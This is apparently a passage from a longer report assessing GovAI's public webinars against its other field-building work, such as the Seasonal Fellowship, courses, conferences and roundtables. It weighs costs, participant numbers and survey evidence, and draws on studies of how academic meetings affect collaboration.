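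The webinar deserves little of the credit for this. OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had both published *Frontier AI Regulation* on their websites on 6 July. Anderljung discussed similar ideas at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In September, Korinek moderated a Brookings webinar, also called *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which included a panel with Hadfield and a separate conversation with Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. GovAI was also writing memos for British officials and lending staff to the government department responsible for AI, both far more direct ways to influence a summit than a webinar. Bengio testified only 19 days after the paper appeared, and any of its 24 authors could have sent him a copy.

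The webinar could offer the authors public criticism from Howard. Nothing in GovAI's account of the paper's influence suggests that officials heard it there.

### How closed was the network?

A sceptic could object that the series mostly circulated ideas among people who already knew each other, many of them close to GovAI's funders or to AI companies. A good deal of evidence supports this. GovAI names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. Davidson worked there, as did Ajeya Cotra, who sat on GovAI's advisory board. Another funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic.

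The ties to OpenAI were especially close in 2022. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had joined GovAI's advisory board in 2021, and both were on OpenAI's board when Altman, its chief executive, opened the 2022 programme. In November 2023 they voted to dismiss him, and both left the board after he returned. There is no evidence that either of them arranged his appearance. In GovAI's transcript, Korinek attributes the invitation to Altman's essay. Still, GovAI was giving a platform to the head of a company that two of its advisers helped to oversee, and Korinek's introduction did not mention this.

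People also moved from GovAI to AI companies. Dafoe went to DeepMind in 2021. Joslyn Barnhart, who introduced the Stiglitz session that year, was at Google DeepMind by the time of the frontier paper. Anne le Roux, whom Korinek thanked for making the first webinar possible, left for Anthropic in 2023. Korinek joined Anthropic's economic advisory council in 2025. These moves can be seen as a success for GovAI, which wants people who understand governance to work where the decisions are made. They also give its researchers a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might later hire them.

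Many of the speakers, however, came from outside this circle. Acemoğlu, Coyle, Autor, Boix, Besley, Landemore and Tang had careers that owed nothing to GovAI, and several were much better known than their hosts. Some were openly hostile to the power of large technology companies. GovAI also invited Howard to attack a paper that its own head of policy had led. It told a commenter on its 2021 report that an anonymous donor was a non-profit funded from outside the AI industry.

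The reply works well for the sessions on economics and democracy, where outsiders did most of the talking. It is weaker for the two 2023 sessions on advanced AI, the subject GovAI cared about most, because the speakers came from a much smaller circle. An employee of the largest funder gave one. At the other, GovAI and OpenAI staff presented the paper, and one of the two outside discussants, Irene Solaiman, had previously worked at OpenAI.

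## How the seminars compare with other ways of building the field

GovAI's webinars lasted about an hour and were open to anyone. Most of its other field-building activities reach fewer people but involve them for much longer. The largest of these, and the one with the most data, is the Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month research programme for people new to AI governance.

### The Seasonal Fellowship

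Fellows work on a supervised research project of their own choice, attend seminars and question sessions with experts, and get to know people already in the field. In the first round, in the summer of 2019, GovAI took 5 fellows from over 250 applicants. The programme grew quickly after GovAI left Oxford.

| Year | Fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | over 250 |
| 2022 | 12 | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 |
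| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 74 or 81 | 18,000 |

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025, 74 in the director's letter and 81 in the section on talent. The higher figure is probably right because it matches both the 125% growth that GovAI reports and its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026, which it describes as an increase of nearly 25%.

GovAI admitted one applicant in 28 in 2023 and one in 270 in 2024, though these rates are approximate because people who start in January presumably apply the year before. GovAI takes the surge in applications as a sign of rising interest in the field and says more mid-career and senior professionals applied. It also reports that applications grew more than 100-fold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 in 2021. That is well below the 2019 figure, so either interest had dropped or GovAI counted differently.

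The timing suggests that the webinars did not recruit many fellows. Applications were low in 2021, after GovAI had held nine webinars in two years, and reached 9,700 in a year with two webinars. Public excitement about AI after ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the rise. The webinars may still have attracted some individuals, and GovAI could find out by asking applicants how they first heard of it.

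In GovAI's first comprehensive survey of former fellows, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the programme had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Respondents also thought the contacts they made had contributed a lot to their later careers, so GovAI planned more events for alumni.

These are estimates of a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the activity. Former fellows have to guess how their careers would have gone otherwise. The 50% is especially hard to interpret because "impact" has no agreed unit. People who found good jobs may also be more likely to answer a survey and to credit the programme. GovAI published neither the number of respondents nor the spread of their answers, so readers can't tell whether a few very large estimates pulled up the average.

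A later figure is better because it describes what people did. About 60% of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. But a programme this selective picks people who would often have found such jobs anyway. If, for example, 45% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in the field, the fellowship's effect would be 15 percentage points, or about 12 people in a cohort of 81. If 60% of them did, the fellowship would have no visible effect on entry to the field.

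GovAI has thousands of rejected applicants and, since 2025, a database of its alumni's careers, so it could compare the two groups. A stricter test would be to choose at random among equally good candidates. Campos, Leon and McQuillin note in *Lost in the Storm* (2018) that Blau and colleagues had data from such a test of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, and could measure its effect on their publications and grants.

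Individual careers are suggestive evidence at best. GovAI presents Lennart Heim as "in many ways an advertisement" for its talent work. He arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a one-year Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and left to lead a team at RAND, an American think tank. There is no comparable public account of someone entering the field through a webinar.

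### Courses and reading lists

A course falls between a webinar and a fellowship. GovAI piloted an eight-week Policy Programme in early 2023 for people who worked, or hoped to work, in American policy. It relaunched the course in 2025 as a twelve-week, part-time remote programme of guided reading, workshops and seminars. Sixteen people finished it, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. With so few people, each answer changed the result by at least six percentage points, and a recommendation measures satisfaction rather than learning. GovAI planned two more rounds for 2026, one aimed at congressional and executive-branch staff and think-tank researchers.

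A syllabus costs even less to produce. In 2020 Jeffrey Ding, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and two co-authors published a GovAI reading list on AI and China. Anyone can use a reading list at any time, but its authors rarely find out who has used it.

GovAI did publish audience figures for some of its other public work. Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI had over 6,000 subscribers in 2019. GovAI also reported more than 14,000 views for a 2020 guide to writing impact statements for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that received about 12,000 abstracts that year. NeurIPS had just started to require the statements, so the guide's readers had to write one by a deadline, while few people watching a webinar on long-run economic growth had such an immediate use for it.

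### Conferences, closed meetings and an office

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what level of risk they would consider unacceptable and how they would stay below it. That November, GovAI and the British government's AI Security Institute held an academic-style conference on how to keep the promise. It brought together 100 people from the companies, universities and civil society, and included presentations on 51 papers. GovAI's seminar page lists fewer than half that many sessions for 2019 to 2024.

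The participants also had a practical use for the results, because the next summit was three months away. GovAI reports that they agreed in several areas and identified questions for later research. A company changing its framework as a result would be better evidence of influence, but GovAI does not report that any did.

GovAI's closed meetings were smaller than its public seminars. In May 2024 it held a roundtable with Chatham House, a London think tank, on using computing power to govern AI, shortly after publishing two papers on the subject. In June a small group of policymakers and experts discussed Britain's role in international AI governance. In October GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ran a workshop on the British government's planned AI bill. A roundtable with the British Foreign Policy Group in September 2025 had only 10–15 participants. They met under the Chatham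 House Rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

That rule allows an official to admit uncertainty or criticise a minister's policy, which would be risky in a recorded webinar. But it also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the discussion and students from learning from it later. A roundtable is still the obvious choice for influencing a particular bill.

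The London office made it easier to hold events between these extremes. GovAI opened it with an evening reception in June 2025, offered co-working space and held several more events there. The November event, two years after the first AI Safety Summit, had talks by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser. That is more serving officials than GovAI's seminar page lists for all its sessions combined. Leung had completed her doctorate at GovAI in 2019, so the centre's long support for her as a researcher probably helped it attract speakers from government.

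An office keeps people together for months. Campos and colleagues write that surveys suggest most academic co-authors work, or once worked, in the same place. This is partly because people take jobs near those they already want to work with, so the surveys overstate how much collaboration a new office would create.

### What the formats cost

GovAI does not publish a separate budget for any of these activities. Its total spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025. About 60% of the 2025 total went on staff, including the fellows' pay. About 20%, or $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including a one-off cost of fitting out the London office. In 2023, GovAI spent $200,000 on travel and venues for the whole organisation.

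At least one large grant was explicitly for field-building. Good Ventures gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to its grant notice, *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI intended to spend the money on research and a "talent pipeline". The notice does not mention public events, and it counts research as a way of building the field, much as Dafoe did in his 2020 essay.

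A webinar needs very little money. In October 2021 a Zoom business licence cost $19.99 a month, according to *Remote talks* (Biermann 2023), a study of economics seminars. GovAI used a different service for at least one session, but the price of software is small compared with the days of staff time needed to invite speakers, brief them and edit a transcript.

A full-time fellow spends roughly 500 hours in the programme, as much time as 500 viewers of a one-hour webinar spend in total. The fellowship can prepare someone for a job, which a single webinar cannot do, but an hour may be enough for someone to discover that the subject exists.

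| Format | People reached | Time per person | Known cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public webinar | Anyone; no audience figures | About an hour | Cheap software and staff time | No direct measure |
| Seasonal Fellowship | 74 or 81 in 2025 | Three months | No separate figure | Alumni survey; job record |
| Policy Programme | 16 finishers in 2025 | Twelve weeks, part-time | No separate figure | Participant survey |
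| Syllabus | Any reader | Up to the reader | Free to use | No direct measure |
| 2024 conference | 100 | One event | No separate figure | 51 papers; GovAI's own account |
| Closed roundtable | 10–15 in September 2025 | One meeting | No separate figure | No public record |
| Shared office | Staff, fellows and visitors | Up to months | About $2.4 million in 2025, including equipment | Indirect, from studies of co-authors |

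### Why the webinars disappeared from GovAI's reports

GovAI's annual reports for 2020 and 2021 listed every webinar it had held. The 2023 report, which runs to March 2024, has no webinar section, although GovAI held five webinars in that period. It lists an article by Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre on preventing an AI catastrophe, for example, but not the webinar they held in January 2024. The 2024 report has no webinar section either.

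The layout of the reports could be the whole explanation for 2023, because GovAI had begun to organise them around research, talent and policy, and a public talk does not fit neatly under any of these. This explanation works less well for 2024, when GovAI added a list of notable external events, made up of the roundtables, the workshop and the conference. However, GovAI held only two webinars that year, and one was a book talk by Ding, who was about to join its board.

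GovAI may also have been thinking of its donors, who can judge a job in government or a citation in Congress more easily than a good discussion. Or it may have moved its talks into the fellowship, which has its own seminars and expert question sessions. The number of fellows tripled between 2022 and 2024, so speakers there had a growing audience of people GovAI had already chosen. By 2023 many other organisations were also holding public events on AI, and one more webinar added less than it had in 2020. These explanations are compatible, and the reports don't show how much each contributed.

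### What studies of academic meetings have found

Researchers have measured the effects of academic meetings much more carefully than the effects of GovAI's programmes. The most useful study, by Campos and colleagues, uses the cancellation of the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in August 2012. Hurricane Isaac forced the association to cancel less than 48 hours before the meeting began. The association had already published the programme, so the researchers knew who would have met.

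They compared the change at this meeting with the change at a similar one, the Midwest Political Science Association's, which had taken place as usual that April:

effect = (*A*₂₀₁₂ − *A*₂₀₀₉₋₁₁) − (*M*₂₀₁₂ − *M*₂₀₀₉₋₁₁)

Here *A* and *M* are the shares of people on each meeting's programme who later wrote a paper with someone else on that programme, not counting co-authors of the paper they were presenting. Subtracting the Midwest change removes trends that affected both meetings. The full analysis also adjusts for differences between individuals and covers 17,467 academics.

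The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of such a collaboration by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The loss was among people from different institutions, the people a field-builder wants to introduce to each other. But participants did not publish measurably fewer papers in total, which suggests that many of them found other co-authors. A contact made at an event can partly replace one that someone would have made elsewhere.

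In absolute terms the loss was small, at 76 pairs by a simple calculation, from a programme of about 4,200 people. In 2009 only about six in every 100,000 possible pairs went on to collaborate. A GovAI panel of five people contains ten pairs. GovAI's speakers had more in common than two random political scientists, so they were surely more likely to collaborate, but it would be unreasonable to expect many joint papers from 20 sessions.

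The cancelled meeting was also a four-day event with workshops and evening sessions, and the study found no clear effect on collaboration between people assigned to the same session. Listening to the same talk may therefore do little by itself, but the evidence is weak because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about half.

In a field experiment at Harvard Medical School, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned people at an event about research grants to small brainstorming groups. Campos and colleagues report that participants were 75% more likely to apply for a grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022) reports that Emma Zajdela and her colleagues followed hundreds of scientists through 12 in-person conferences and recorded who was in which room. In *Catalyzing collaborations*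 (2021), they attribute team formation to the interactions that organisers had prescribed, and their model predicted the new teams better than seven alternatives.

Both results favour fellowships and small workshops, where people have to work on something together. Webinar viewers can type in questions, but they don't work with each other. The speakers do talk to each other, though often for only a few minutes.

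Talks can also draw attention to research. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin used the same hurricane and 29,142 articles to find that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. This effect could plausibly carry over to a webinar, since it depends on people hearing about the work. It would matter more for a new draft such as Tom Davidson's than for the work of Joseph Stiglitz, which economists already knew.

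Moving seminars online changes who gets that attention. Biermann collected 12,335 economics seminars at 270 institutions and compared each series before and after the pandemic forced it online. The average distance between host and speaker rose by 32%. Women gave a larger share of the talks, but so did the most productive economists, who displaced less prominent ones. A famous professor may agree to give an hour-long talk online but refuse one that requires a two-day trip.

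This helps to explain how a research group with nine core members could book Acemoğlu, Coyle and Stiglitz for its first webinar. The drawback for field-building is that online slots tend to go to the people who need the exposure least. Giving discussant roles to younger researchers, such as Ding in 2020, can offset this a little.

Newcomers seem to have found it hard to make contacts during the pandemic. In the survey *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 67.5% of the 780 respondents to this question said the pandemic had hurt their ability to network, and about 20% said it had helped. Respondents in their late twenties were more negative than those in their forties. The survey asked about the pandemic as a whole, so closed borders and empty campuses explain some of this, and a webinar may still have been better than no event.
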